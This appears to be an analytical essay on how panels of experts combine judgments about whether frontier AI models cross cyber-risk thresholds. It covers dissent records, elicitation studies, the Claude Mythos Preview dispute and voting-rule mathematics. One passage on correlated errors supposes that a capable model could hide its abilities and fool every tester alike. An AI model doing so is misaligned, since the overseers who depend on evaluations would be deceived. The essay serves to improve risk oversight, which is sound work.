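SB 53 requires a large developer releasing a new frontier model to publish summaries of its catastrophic risk assessments and state how far outside evaluators were involved. The developer can comply without revealing that the evaluators disagreed with it. The act forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, so a company that claimed unanimity after a split might break the law, unless the claim was reasonable and made in good faith. The act also bars retaliation against employees who assess the most serious risks when they report certain dangers, and requires large developers to give them an anonymous internal channel for reporting.

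OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet both sets of requirements. The framework commits the company to documenting why it considers a model's risks acceptable and when that reasoning might fail, drawing on advice from its Safety Advisory Group and outside experts. This record presents the case for proceeding. It would be much more informative with a small addition to either set of rules that required the company to include the strongest remaining objection and respond to it.

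### What a dissent record should contain

Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that nobody can develop safety standards while outsiders have to trust opaque judgements. She writes that companies rarely make claims about risk in a form that others can clearly confirm or refute. Her subject is loss of control over AI, but others also cannot clearly confirm or refute a cyber dissent that consists of "I remain concerned".

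For the record to be useful, every expert, not only the dissenter, should state the exact claim, their probability that it is true, the evidence they relied on, the assumption in dispute, and the observation that would settle it.

| Entry | Expert at 0.10 | Expert at 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Exact claim | Version 3 of the model can break into at least five of ten listed hardened systems, with no human help after the start | The same |
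| Evidence relied on | 40 failed runs by two teams, each stopped after six hours | One success after 19 hours, with complete logs |
| Probability that the claim is true | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| Assumption in dispute | The time limit made little difference | The time limit caused most of the failures |
| Observation that would settle it | Ten 48-hour runs on each system, with the same tools | The same |

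The experts should also state what they would believe if the disputed assumption turned out to be true or false. Suppose both would say 0.95 if the time limit caused most of the failures and 0.05 if it didn't. If an expert gives that explanation a probability $q$, her overall estimate is

$$0.95q + 0.05(1-q)$$

An estimate of 0.90 then corresponds to a $q$ of about 0.94, and an estimate of 0.10 to a $q$ of about 0.06. The two experts agree about everything except the time limit. A board that put $q$ at 0.30 could calculate its own estimate, 0.32, without deciding which expert to trust more.

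The company should add its decision, its action cut-off and a short answer to each dissent. It should also name a person who must reopen the decision if someone makes the observation that would settle the disagreement, because no one had that duty in the dispute over the tubes. Over several releases, the records would also provide real questions for scoring the experts, at least where later evidence settles the claim.

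### Objections to publishing

People who don't want to act can use published doubt as an excuse. The tobacco industry is the standard example. One of its executives wrote in a 1969 memo that "doubt is our product". On the invented panel, anyone who wanted the model released could point to the four experts who gave estimates of 0.20 or below and demand that the company wait for agreement before restricting it.

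The best way to keep published dissent from delaying restrictions is to set the cut-off for action before the experts answer. If their combined estimate is above it, the company restricts the model even if some of them disagree. Nuclear regulators can similarly base a plant's earthquake requirements on the mean hazard while keeping the full range on record. If the company left out the dissent and announced a confident verdict, and the lone dissenter turned out to be right, people would have good reason to distrust its next verdict.

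The danger from technical details is more serious, because attackers can learn where to look even from a note on which part of a browser failed. The evidence entry is usually the risky one, so until maintainers have fixed the flaw, the company can publish the other entries in general terms and give the full record to a regulator or trusted assessor. SB 53 sensibly requires developers that redact the documents it covers to describe, as far as they safely can, what kind of information they removed and why, and to keep the unredacted version for five years.

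It is harder to settle who decides what counts as dangerous. Anthropic justified its redactions to METR's November assessment by saying the information could help competitors move faster, which is partly a safety argument and partly a commercial one. A company also has an interest in treating embarrassing evidence as sensitive. An outside security expert with no stake in the launch could review contested redactions, and the company could promise never to redact a probability or the existence of a dissent.

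Named dissenters may also face pressure from managers, colleagues who own shares or strangers online. Intelligence estimates attribute dissents to agencies, which protects individual analysts, but a company panel of five gives its members much less protection. Even an unnamed expert is easy to identify if only one person on the panel ran the 19-hour test. On Montserrat, semi-confidential estimates made it easier for scientists to be frank. Some cyber experts would probably soften their figures if they expected the press to publish them.

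For these reasons, the published record should normally give each expert's role and relevant experience but not her name, unless she wants to be named. The board and the regulator can keep the names. Requiring every expert to submit a record also helps, because an expert who objects then fills in the same form as her colleagues instead of starting a formal dispute. She would still need protection if her employer identified her. SB 53 gives some protection to employees who assess the most serious risks, but an outside specialist hired for a week may be protected only by her contract.

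## Whether experts disagree about the model or about what the tests show

The rule for combining expert judgments should depend on why the experts disagree. They may have read the question differently, seen different evidence, or hold different views on what a test result predicts about real attacks. They may also agree on all of that and differ only in how much risk they would accept. Averaging treats these cases alike, even though a short conversation can clear up a misreading and learning what a test predicts may take months of research.

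### One set of tests, two conclusions

A small study by the nonprofit SaferAI, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (Murray, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025), published every expert's figures and many of their reasons. Cybersecurity experts considered a criminal gang that had already got into a large company's systems by sending deceptive emails. They estimated the chance that the gang would succeed in creating and installing malware with an AI model's help. The organisers told them that the chance was 25% without AI, a baseline from professional forecasters in another study.

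Each question described one task from the hacking benchmark Cybench and asked for the gang's chance of success if that was the hardest task its AI could solve. The fastest human team had solved the easiest of the five tasks in seven minutes and the hardest in five and a half hours. The experts had little room to disagree about what the AI could do on the benchmark, since the questions stated it.

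The two-hour workshop followed the IDEA protocol. Each task was given 15 minutes, including five minutes of discussion in one of two groups. The organisers put people from the same organisation in different groups.

The organisers invited 20 experts, of whom 11 accepted and nine took part. Two left after the first hour, so seven answered every question. The organisers then excluded two people who had misinterpreted the question, which left five estimates for each of the last three tasks.

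| Hardest task the AI can solve | Fastest human team | Group A, final estimates (%) | Group B, final estimates (%) | Mean of all (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It Has Begun | 7 minutes | 28, 29, 28, 28 | 25.5, 30, 25.5 | 28 |
| Network Tools | 42 minutes | 45, 41, 35, 45 | 27, 28, 28 | 36 |
| Unbreakable | 2 hours 3 minutes | 40, 32, 45 | 30, 30 | 35 |
| Just Another Pickle Jail | 4 hours 4 minutes | 60, 55, 60 | 33, 33 | 48 |
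| Frog WAF | 5 hours 30 minutes | 70, 70, 75 | 38, 38 | 58 |

Group A reasoned that many gangs have little technical skill, so an AI that solves hard problems would help them a lot. Group B saw the tasks as isolated puzzles, unlike real malware development, which involves handling many connected problems at once. Group B also thought that few criminals know how to get good work out of an AI.

The groups were about one point apart on the easiest task and 34 points apart on the hardest. They disputed whether an AI that can solve a hard task would be much use to a criminal, but didn't seem to differ much over how hard the tasks were. One member of Group B wrote of the fourth task, "I could not do this challenge within 4hrs", but still gave a final estimate of 33%, only eight points above the baseline.

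### What the mean of 48% hides

The mean estimate for the fourth task is 48%, and no expert's final estimate was within six points of it. The mean implies that the AI adds 23 percentage points to the gang's chance of success, while Group A's figures imply 33 and Group B's imply eight. A company might well withhold a model that adds 33 points and release one that adds eight.

A different formula doesn't help. The logarithmic pool also gives 48%. The median is 55%, which is simply the lowest estimate in Group A.

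The mean also depends on how many experts happened to be in each group. Three of the five remaining experts were in Group A, so the mean gives that group's theory a weight of 60%. If two had been in Group A and three in Group B, and each group's typical answer had stayed the same, the mean would have been 43%, although nobody would have learned anything new about criminals or AI.

Discussion brought the estimates within each group closer together, which made each group look more certain. Group A's first estimates for the fourth task were 55%, 40% and 60%, and its final ones were 60%, 55% and 60%. Group B moved from 35% and 32% to 33% and 33%. The gap between the groups' averages grew from 18 points to 25. If all five experts had talked together, they might have settled on one of the two theories and reported near-agreement on a figure that another panel would have rejected. Running two separate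 groups is an easy way to check whether a consensus depends on who took part.

Some of the spread may come from the wording of the questions. Experts asked how strong the company's defences were, how long the gang had, and whether the AI could solve the task every time or only once. Murray and colleagues noticed that they were making slightly different assumptions. One member of Group B lowered their estimate for the easiest task from 75% to 30% after the discussion, which looks more like a corrected misunderstanding than a change of mind about AI.

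Five people in a two-hour workshop can't show what experts in general believe. Some participants also felt pulled to raise their estimate with each task because the tasks were ordered by difficulty. Models at the time, such as OpenAI's o1, could reliably solve only the easier tasks, and the study estimated their effect at five to ten points. But Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview essentially saturates Cybench. The strongest models therefore now belong at the bottom of the table, where the two groups disagreed most.

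### Nine experts on a ransomware attack

A larger study, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues), followed in December 2025. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts approached took part. They considered ransomware attacks on small companies, in which a gang steals a company's data, locks its systems and demands payment. The study divided the risk into ten factors, such as the number of gangs, the attacks each attempts per year, the chance of success at each step and the cost to the victim.

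This study also followed the IDEA protocol. Each expert gave an estimate and a range for every factor at five levels of AI ability, making 50 sets of figures per expert. The experts revised their figures after an online discussion.

Estimates of numbers and costs varied far more than estimates of probabilities, partly because a probability can't exceed 100%. The estimates of numbers and costs also spread further apart as the AI's assumed ability rose. The experts broadly agreed on how the AI would help a gang break in, because the harder benchmark tasks involved exploiting flaws that could let an attacker into a system. One of their sharpest disagreements was over whether the victim would pay. Some thought an AI could find more damaging data and write more persuasive demands. Others thought payment depended on company policy and professional negotiators. Many found it hard to infer anything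 about extortion from a hacking test.

Some disputes were about how cybercrime works rather than about AI. One side argued that the main barrier to joining a ransomware operation isn't technical, since the LockBit group asked new partners for a deposit of one bitcoin. The other replied that newcomers could work alone with old, published code. No test of a model can settle this, but an investigator who follows criminal gangs might.

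The study also checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their best guesses were far from the group's mean, as one might expect if they knew their colleagues disagreed. Each expert's correlation between distance from the mean and width of range fell between 0.08 and 0.8, with an average of 0.38. A low correlation may be a sign of overconfidence, but it may also mean that the expert has seen something the others haven't, in which case a narrow range far from the mean is reasonable.

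To combine the answers, Murray and colleagues ran a simulation that repeatedly picked one expert at random, with equal chances, and calculated the yearly damage from that expert's estimates alone. This is a linear pool of the experts' whole accounts of the risk. Suppose one expert thinks AI doubles each of four factors, so the total risk is 16 times as large, and another thinks it changes nothing. The simulation would give an average of 8.5 times, with half the results at 16 and half at one. If the organisers averaged each factor across the experts before multiplying, they would get a single figure of about five times, which wouldn't show that the experts disagreed.

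The study compared the nine people with five simulated experts, each played by Claude Sonnet 4.5 as a different specialist. The simulated experts' probability estimates were within 6% of the human figures on average. Their estimates of numbers and costs were up to 70% lower, and the humans' estimate of the total increase in risk was sometimes more than ten times theirs. The simulated experts also differed less from one another, much as the personas in Lorenz and Fritz's panels did.

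### Agreement on the total, disagreement on the parts

Halstead and Righetti (2026) surveyed cybersecurity experts and "superforecasters" (people with excellent records in forecasting tournaments) about data-damaging worms, which are programs that spread between computers by themselves and destroy or lock files. Their study from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, shows the spread of opinion by charting the median and the middle half of each group's answers and describing some of the extremes.

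One question was whether a team of 100 state-level hackers could develop an "elite exploit" within a year. Such an exploit works against widely used software, needs no action by the victim and gives the attacker extensive control. Some experts put the chance at 1% to 5%, and several others put it above 50%. The median was 27%, but only four experts answered in that round, so it is probably just the midpoint between the low and high estimates.

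The survey also asked how likely it was that at least one such team would launch a destructive worm if it could.

| Question about teams of 100 state-level hackers | Authors' median | Experts' median | Superforecasters' median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Could develop an elite exploit in a year | 33% | 27% | 70% |
| At least one would launch a worm in a year, if able | 4% | 57% | 18% |

Multiplying the two medians gives about 15% for the experts and 13% for the superforecasters. These figures are rough because they leave out the other steps in making a worm, but they show how two groups can nearly agree on a total for opposite reasons. If new evidence proved that these teams could write elite exploits, the experts' figure would rise to 57% and the superforecasters' only to 18%. Halstead and Righetti report the same pattern more generally, with broad agreement on the size of the overall risk and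 wide disagreement on specific parts of it.

They also used a method that a threshold panel could copy. To learn what a dangerous capability would lead to, they told respondents to assume a trial had already found that access to AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop elite exploits within three months. Under that assumption, the median estimate of the chance of at least one worm attack causing $10 billion of damage in 2026 roughly tripled. A panel that asks separately what the model can do and what would follow can see which of the two its experts dispute.

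Respondents still disagreed about what to do when the capability was held constant. They differed widely on how much safeguards would reduce the risk and how much a four-month head start for defenders would help. They had no chance to discuss their answers, so some of the differences may come from misunderstandings.

### The dispute over Claude Mythos Preview

In April 2026, Anthropic limited access to Claude Mythos Preview because of what it called a leap in the model's ability to find software flaws and build exploits for them. Fox's *5 Takes on Mythos* describes views ranging from the belief that damage could reach hundreds of billions of dollars to the belief that small, open models could do similar things. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* urged policymakers to treat the model as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

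*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, an essay by a specialist in testing systems for weaknesses, summarises the positions on both sides. The sceptics included the security writer Bruce Schneier and the AI commentator Gary Marcus, who both cited research by the security company AISLE. Others were Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer software curl, and a writer or publication called Point Estimate. On the other side, the security company XBOW called Mythos "a major advance", and Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, credited it with finding hundreds of flaws.

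| Who | Claim | Source of the disagreement | Later evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Point Estimate | OpenAI's GPT-5.5 does about as well on hacking benchmarks | Different evidence | Newer tests show a large lead for Mythos in building exploits |
| AISLE, cited by Schneier and Marcus | Cheap models can find the same flaws | Different readings of "find" | Other models mostly failed when they had to search without detailed hints |
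| Stenberg and Mozilla | Mythos found one minor flaw in curl, but hundreds in Firefox | Different views of what a result predicts | Still unclear how much better Mythos is at finding flaws |

The evidence differed partly because two versions of the model shared a name. Epoch AI found that some evaluators had tested an early version close to GPT-5.5 in capability, while the companies with access had a much stronger version from April. The UK AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Mythos took over a simulated company network in three of ten attempts but could not complete a second test range, called Cooling Tower. The April version later completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts.

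Many of the early benchmarks were also nearly saturated. On the harder ExploitBench, Mythos reached the most serious level of attack on 16 to 18 of 41 flaws, and GPT-5.5 on one or two. Epoch AI combined about 15 benchmarks and estimated that Mythos was seven months ahead of the earlier trend (90% range of three to 13 months) and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead. These results settle the argument about exploits. People who had called the two models equal may have reported their results accurately, and asking which version and which tests they had used would have been more useful than averaging their view with Anthropic's.

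AISLE's research shows that whether a model can "find" a flaw can depend on what "find" means. AISLE gave eight models the relevant pieces of code, with hints about what to look for. All eight recognised a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system, and one fully identified a subtler flaw in another system, OpenBSD. The security company Semgrep then gave other models the files that contained these flaws and simply asked them to find vulnerabilities. None found either flaw. Cheap models could therefore recognise a flaw that someone had pointed out, which is easier than finding it.

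AISLE later rediscovered the FreeBSD flaw by building software that narrowed the search before a cheap model analyzed the code. If the threshold concerns what attackers could do, results obtained with search software they could build themselves should count. But AISLE didn't test whether the cheap models could write working exploits, and exploit writing was half of Anthropic's claim.

Accounts of how much skill a user needs also seem to conflict, but they can both be true. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic's Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quoted an unnamed person who said Mythos found more than earlier models did, even with weaker instructions. In the same month, Axios' *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026) reported that people still need to direct such models and check their work. The first account is relevant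 to thresholds about helping novices, and the second to thresholds that require a model to work alone.

The results from curl and Firefox are harder to reconcile. Stenberg called Mythos "an amazingly successful marketing stunt" after it found only one low-severity flaw in curl. But people and AI tools had already examined curl extremely thoroughly. If few flaws remain, a brilliant model and a mediocre one will both find almost nothing, so the result is weak evidence of how capable Mythos is. Firefox is a much larger target, and Mozilla attributed 271 of the 423 flaws it fixed in April to Mythos. But Anthropic had committed up to $100 million in free use of the model to such searches, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with that much effort.

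*Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?* concludes, based partly on XBOW's own benchmark, that Mythos is probably much better than other models at both finding and exploiting flaws. Epoch AI accepts the large gain in exploiting flaws but considers the gain in finding them unclear. Epoch AI's caution seems better justified, since it could not confirm the details of XBOW's benchmark. A fair test would give Mythos and an older model the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each found.

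Commercial interests made people doubt each other's evidence. *Against credulous AI hype* argues that readers should treat developers' release documents as advertising. The warning is reasonable, but it applies to sceptics too. AISLE sells an AI product for finding flaws, and Schneier advises the company. The best remedy is testing by people with nothing to sell. AISI also acknowledged that it could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended systems, because its simulated networks had no active defenders.

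Some of the argument was about whether Mythos was a surprise, which has no bearing on whether it crosses a capability threshold. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz thought the model didn't break the trend, given its size and the time that had passed, but that its cyber ability had still reached a frightening level. A sceptic who says "this is what we expected" and an official who says "this is dangerous" may have the same estimate of what the model can do.

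### What would settle each disagreement

Organisers can usually find out why experts disagree by asking each one what result would count as crossing the threshold, what evidence she has seen, and what she thinks that evidence implies for a real attack. They should ask in that order, because misreadings of the threshold are the easiest problem to correct and can be mistaken for any of the others.

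| Source of the split | Typical sign | What would settle it | What to do until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different readings | Experts describe different conditions for a "yes" | A clearer scenario, or a ruling from whoever wrote the threshold | Don't combine the answers; ask again |
| Different evidence | Experts cite different versions, tools or logs | Shared evidence and repeated tests | Give a documented success more weight than a vote would |
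| Different views of what tests predict | Experts agree on the scores but not on the danger | Trials that measure how much attackers gain | Average the rival theories, with weights that someone has argued for |
| Different tolerance of risk | Experts give similar probabilities but different advice | An explicit policy choice | Let the accountable decision-maker set the cut-off |

A clearer scenario for the SaferAI pilot would have specified the company's defences, how long the gang had and how many attempts the AI could make. Drafting these details takes an afternoon or two, and a developer can reuse them for every model. Sharing evidence is also quick unless some of it is secret.

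Only research can settle a disagreement about what the tests predict. If an AI can solve the pilot's fourth task, a trial could give it to 30 teams with the skills of a typical gang and ask them to get malware working on a realistic, defended practice network. Group B's estimate implies about ten successes, and Group A's implies 17 or 18. A trial of that size would favor the wrong group less than one time in ten. If Group B were right, showing that the AI helped at all would be much harder, because distinguishing a 33% success rate with the AI from 25% without it would take hundreds of teams.

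Trials like this take too long to inform a decision due next week, but a company can run them on its previous model. The next panel would then have a measured link between test scores and attackers' success, along with seed questions that bear directly on the disagreement between the pilot's two groups.

No trial can settle how much risk is acceptable. In *Have Mythos' cyber capabilities been overstated?*, Wiblin put himself at "50/50" on the title's question. Two people who shared his uncertainty could still disagree about releasing the model, because one might worry more about a leap in hacking ability and the other about losing a tool that defenders need. A company that averaged their recommendations would adopt a policy on risk that nobody chose. The board or a regulator should instead state in advance how much lost defensive work it would accept to avoid a given amount of harm.

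## How the choice of rule changes go or no-go decisions

Once a board has stated how much defensive work it would give up to avoid a given harm, it has nearly set an action cut-off. The choice of aggregation rule changes the decision only when the rules give results on opposite sides of that cut-off. If two rules combine the same answers into 0.12 and 0.20, a company with a cut-off of 0.25 releases the model under both.

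### From costs to a cut-off

Let $p$ be the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, $F$ the cost of a false alarm and $M$ the cost of a miss. Releasing the model is a mistake only if it has crossed, so the expected loss from release is $pM$. Restricting it is a mistake only if it hasn't, so the expected loss from restriction is $(1-p)F$. The company should restrict the model when

$$pM > (1-p)F, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{F}{F+M}$$

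The cut-off depends only on how many times worse a miss is than a false alarm. If a miss is three times as bad, the cut-off is 1/(1+3), or 0.25. At ten times as bad it is 0.09, and at 100 times it is 0.01.

Doctors face the same problem when they decide whether to treat someone who may not be ill. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* (Nixon, Momotaz and colleagues, 2024) traces the formula to work by Pauker and Kassirer almost 50 years earlier. In their version, each loss is the difference between the outcomes of the wrong action and the right one. $M$ is therefore the extra harm from releasing a dangerous model instead of restricting it, which can be much less than all the harm attackers do with it. If attackers could easily get an equally capable model elsewhere, restricting this one would prevent little harm, and the cut-off should be higher.

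The cut-off also depends on whose losses count. Suppose the company and defenders each lose 10 units from a false alarm, while a miss leads to losses of 10 for the company and 90 for everyone else. The company would set the cut-off at 0.50 if it counted only its own losses, and at 0.17 if it counted everyone's. A board or regulator therefore has good reason to ask how the company chose its cut-off.

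### The same five experts under different rules

The invented panel gave probabilities of 0.05, 0.10, 0.10, 0.20 and 0.90. The table applies five rules to those answers, counting a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm. In the two voting rules, each expert votes to restrict the model if her probability is above the cut-off of 0.25.

| Rule | Result | Decision | Cost ratio above which the rule restricts |
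|---|---|---|---|
| One vote is enough to restrict | 1 vote of 5 | Restrict | 0.11 |
| Mean | 0.27 | Restrict | 2.7 |
| Logarithmic pool | 0.21 | Release | 3.7 |
| Median | 0.10 | Release | 9 |
| Majority vote | 1 vote of 5 | Release | 9 |

The last column shows how many times worse a miss must be than a false alarm before the company would restrict the model. If the company considers a miss 20 times as bad, all five formulas lead to the same decision. At a ratio of three, the decision depends on which of two ordinary ways of averaging the company uses.

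The median and the majority vote always give the same decision on a panel with an odd number of members, because the middle expert determines both. A one-vote rule is equivalent to acting on the highest estimate.

The mean restricts the model only narrowly. Let $w$ be the weight of the expert at 0.90, and let the other four, whose estimates average 0.1125, share the rest equally. The weighted mean is

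$$0.90w + 0.1125(1-w)$$

which falls below 0.25 when $w$ is less than about 17.5%. With equal weights she has 20%, so a slightly below-average score on the seed questions would be enough to release the model. Inviting a sixth expert who answers 0.10 would have the same effect, because the plain mean would fall to 0.24. Neither change involves any new evidence about what the model can do.

### How many votes it should take

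One set of answers can't show which rule is better. That depends on how often each rule errs over many models.

Sah and Stiglitz (1988), in *Committees, Hierarchies and Polyarchies*, studied this trade-off for committees that accept or reject projects. Requiring more members to approve a project keeps out more bad projects but also more good ones. A threshold panel faces the same trade-off when it decides whether to approve a model's release.

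Suppose five independent experts each detect a true crossing 70% of the time and raise a false alarm 20% of the time. The company restricts the model if at least $k$ of them raise the alarm. Its chances of a miss and of a false alarm are

$$\text{miss} = \sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\binom{5}{j}0.7^j\,0.3^{5-j}, \qquad \text{false alarm} = \sum_{j=k}^{5}\binom{5}{j}0.2^j\,0.8^{5-j}$$

If one vote is enough, the company misses a crossing only when all five experts miss it, which happens 0.2% of the time (0.3⁵). But when the model hasn't crossed the threshold, at least one expert raises a false alarm 67% of the time.

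Suppose also that one model in five has crossed the threshold. The expected loss per model is then 0.2 × $M$ × the miss rate, plus 0.8 × $F$ × the false alarm rate. The table gives this loss in units of $F$ for three values of $M/F$.

| Votes needed to restrict | Misses | False alarms | Cost if a miss is 3 times as bad | 10 times | 100 times |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 67% | 0.54 | 0.54 | **0.59** |
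| Two | 3% | 26% | 0.23 | **0.27** | 0.83 |
| Three | 16% | 6% | **0.14** | 0.37 | 3.31 |

Requiring three alarms from the five experts gives the lowest expected loss if a missed crossing is three times as bad as a false alarm. Requiring two is best if it is ten times as bad, and requiring one is best if it is 100 times as bad. This is because the company should require the smallest number of alarms that raises the probability of a crossing above its cut-off for action. With these experts, that probability is 1.7% after one alarm, 14% after two and 60% after three. A one-alarm rule therefore makes sense on this panel only if the company is willing to restrict a model that has a 1.7% chance of having crossed the threshold.

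Sah and Stiglitz proved that a simple majority is best when members are equally prone to both kinds of error and accepting a randomly chosen project without review is, on average, no better or worse than rejecting it. If one model in five has crossed the threshold, the second condition holds when a miss is four times as bad as a false alarm. They also found that the best number of votes to require rises with the size of the committee, but by less than the number of members added. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, a panel of the experts in the example should require two alarms if it has five members, four if it has ten and nine if it has 20.

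A one-vote rule is unusually sensitive to a single poor expert. If a sixth member joined who raised the alarm at random half the time, the false alarm rate would rise from 67% to 84%, and adding a good seventh expert would raise it again, to 87%. *Variable Competence and Collective Performance* shows that, in general, adding a competent voter can make up for an incompetent one under a majority rule, but not always when one member can overturn everyone else.

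When experts differ in ability, the best rule gives them different numbers of votes. Ben-Yashar and Nitzan (1997), in *The Optimal Decision Rule for Fixed-Size Committees in Dichotomous Choice Situations*, derived it. As Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich (2007), in *First and Second Best Voting Rules in Committees*, restate the result, the committee adds up the weights of the members on one side and compares the total with a fixed number that reflects the costs and the prior probability. For an expert who detects a share $d$ of crossings and raises false alarms at a rate $f$, the weight is

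$$\ln\frac{d(1-f)}{f(1-d)}$$

An expert with the 70% detection rate and 20% false-alarm rate above has a weight of 2.2. One who detects 90% of crossings and raises false alarms 5% of the time has a weight of 5.1. If she replaced one of the five experts, a company with a cost ratio of ten should restrict the model when she and any one colleague raise the alarm, or when three colleagues do without her. If only she raised the alarm, the probability that the model had crossed the threshold would be 8%, just under the 9% cut-off.

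A badly chosen rule can give honest experts a reason to hide their views. Suppose the company uses a one-vote rule although a miss is only three times as bad as a false alarm. An expert who has seen something worrying knows that her vote changes the result only if the other four stay silent. In that case the probability of a crossing would be 1.7%, far below the 25% cut-off, so if she shares the company's aims, she should stay silent too. Ben-Yashar and Milchtaich show that no expert gains by voting against her honest opinion if the committee uses the best weighted rule. If experts of differing ability have equal votes, even the best choice of $k$ doesn't guarantee this.

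### When experts make the same mistakes

The error rates above assume that the experts err independently. The mathematician Condorcet made the same assumption in a theorem he published in 1785. He showed that if voters err independently and each is more likely to be right than wrong, a majority's chance of error falls toward zero as the group grows. With 25 experts of the kind in the example, a majority would miss about 2% of crossings and raise false alarms less than 0.1% of the time.

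Dietrich and Spiekermann (2016), in *Jury Theorems*, argue that the theorem's two conditions, competence and independence, are in tension. Cyber experts, for example, become competent by learning the same methods. They judge a model well by reading the best evidence, which is usually the same file, so they are exposed to the same flaws.

Suppose the five experts rely on one shared piece of evidence and vote identically for half of all models, but vote independently for the other half. Each expert's accuracy is unchanged.

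| Votes needed to restrict | Misses, independent | Misses, half shared | False alarms, independent | False alarms, half shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 0.2% | 15% | 67% | 44% |
| Two | 3% | 17% | 26% | 23% |
| Three | 16% | 23% | 6% | 13% |

When the experts' judgments are not independent, the one-vote rule loses most of its protection against misses, which was the main reason to choose it. At cost ratios of three and ten, the best number of votes to require stays the same, although the expected cost nearly doubles at ten. At a ratio of 100, the company would do better to restrict every model without consulting the panel, because even if all five experts say that a model is safe, the probability that it has crossed the threshold is 6%, compared with 0.2% if the experts were independent.

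There is little direct data on how often cyber experts err together, but Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, measured this for AI models using 174,384 votes from 28 language models on four tasks with known answers, such as whether a computer program was correct. Between models from different families, the errors had an average underlying correlation of about 0.6, where zero means independence and one means the errors have a single common source. At that correlation, under Li and Hai's formula for a very large committee, a majority of voters who are each right 80% of the time would still be wrong 14% of the time. When one model was asked repeatedly, the typical correlation was 1.00, and a majority of three answers was barely better than one answer.

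Li and Hai then chose the number of votes required in each committee using half of the test items and tested that choice on the other half. Matching the number of votes to the loss from each kind of error, while treating errors as independent, reduced the overall loss by 13% compared with a simple majority. Allowing for correlation reduced it by a further 3% of the original loss. So a company that doesn't know how correlated its experts' errors are should still match its rule to the loss from each kind of error. However, the result comes from language models on short, familiar tasks. Also, if one model in five is over the threshold, the losses Li and Hai tested correspond to ratios of only one to 16.

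Li and Hai show that unanimous approval can be weaker evidence than a split vote if voters err together more often on bad cases than on good ones. This could happen on a threshold panel if a capable model hid its ability and fooled every tester in the same way. Organisers can make the experts more independent by giving them different tools and targets before the first vote. Each expert would then know less, a tension Dietrich and Spiekermann describe, so the experts should pool their results after the first vote and vote again.

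### Limited access and further tests

A company can often give vetted defenders full access to a model while everyone else gets a version with filters. Suppose this would prevent 80% of the harm from a miss and cause 30% of the losses from holding the model back unnecessarily. With $M = 3F$, the expected losses are

| Choice | Expected loss, in units of $F$ |
|---|---|
| Full release | $3p$ |
| Limited access | $0.6p + 0.3(1-p)$ |
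| Hold back | $1-p$ |

Full release has the lowest expected loss if the probability of a crossing is below 0.11, limited access if it is between 0.11 and 0.54, and holding back if it is above 0.54. The mean (0.27) and the logarithmic pool (0.21) led to opposite decisions when the company had only two choices, but both now lead to limited access. The median (0.10) is just below the lower threshold, so it still leads to full release. A good middle option therefore makes the choice of rule less important, but that choice can still change the decision.

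The width of the middle range depends on how well the filters work. In tests where people tried to trick models into helping with forbidden cyber work, OpenAI found that Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. If each refusal rate equaled the share of harm prevented, limited access would be best between 0.10 and 0.73 with Astra's filters and between 0.14 and 0.36 with Sol's. The real ranges are probably narrower, since attackers can keep trying after a refusal.

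Limiting access also does harm when the alarm is false, as OpenAI acknowledged with Astra. But a company can reduce this harm over time by admitting more defenders. In November 2026, OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* introduced a model for security research and announced wider access for trusted defenders.

Voting rules can include a middle option too. *Special Majorities Rationalized* (Goodin and List, 2003) examines symmetrical rules that require a large majority for either answer and so often give no verdict. A panel of five could require four votes to release a model and four to hold it back, with limited access or more testing if neither side gets four. With the independent experts above, this rule would release 3% of the models that have crossed the threshold and hold back 0.7% of those that haven't. But the panel would reach no verdict on 44% of the models that have crossed and 26% of those that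 haven't.

More testing is worthwhile only if the result could change the decision. In *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine*, Jacobs, Keter and colleagues (2023) give the example of a patient with a suspicious spot on the lung. No doctor would start chemotherapy at once, but ordering a scan or a biopsy requires much less certainty.

Suppose a further test of the AI model would detect 80% of crossings and give a false alarm 10% of the time. Suppose also, for simplicity, that the company can only release the model or hold it back, and that it holds the model back if the probability of a crossing is above 0.25.

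| Combined probability | Best decision now | Expected loss now | Expected loss after the test | Value of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (median) | Release | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| 0.21 (logarithmic pool) | Release | 0.64 | 0.21 | 0.43 |
| 0.27 (mean) | Hold back | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.50 |
| 0.90 (highest estimate) | Hold back | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |

A company that uses the mean should run the test if the delay would do less than half as much harm as a false alarm. One that acts on the highest estimate should skip it, because even a reassuring result would leave the probability at 0.67. This test can change the decision only if the combined probability is between 0.04 and 0.60. So the aggregation rule affects how much testing the company should do as well as what it does afterwards.

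### Fixing the rule before the results

A company that can choose its rule after seeing the answers can usually find one that gives the verdict it wants. Suppose it announces that two alarms are enough, but its leaders prefer to release and can switch to one or three afterwards. They will require three whenever that changes the verdict, and the miss rate will be 16% instead of the advertised 3%. Leaders who want to look cautious could instead require only one, which would give a false alarm rate of 67%. This can happen without dishonesty, because each rule has respectable arguments behind it and the convenient one will tend to seem the most reasonable.

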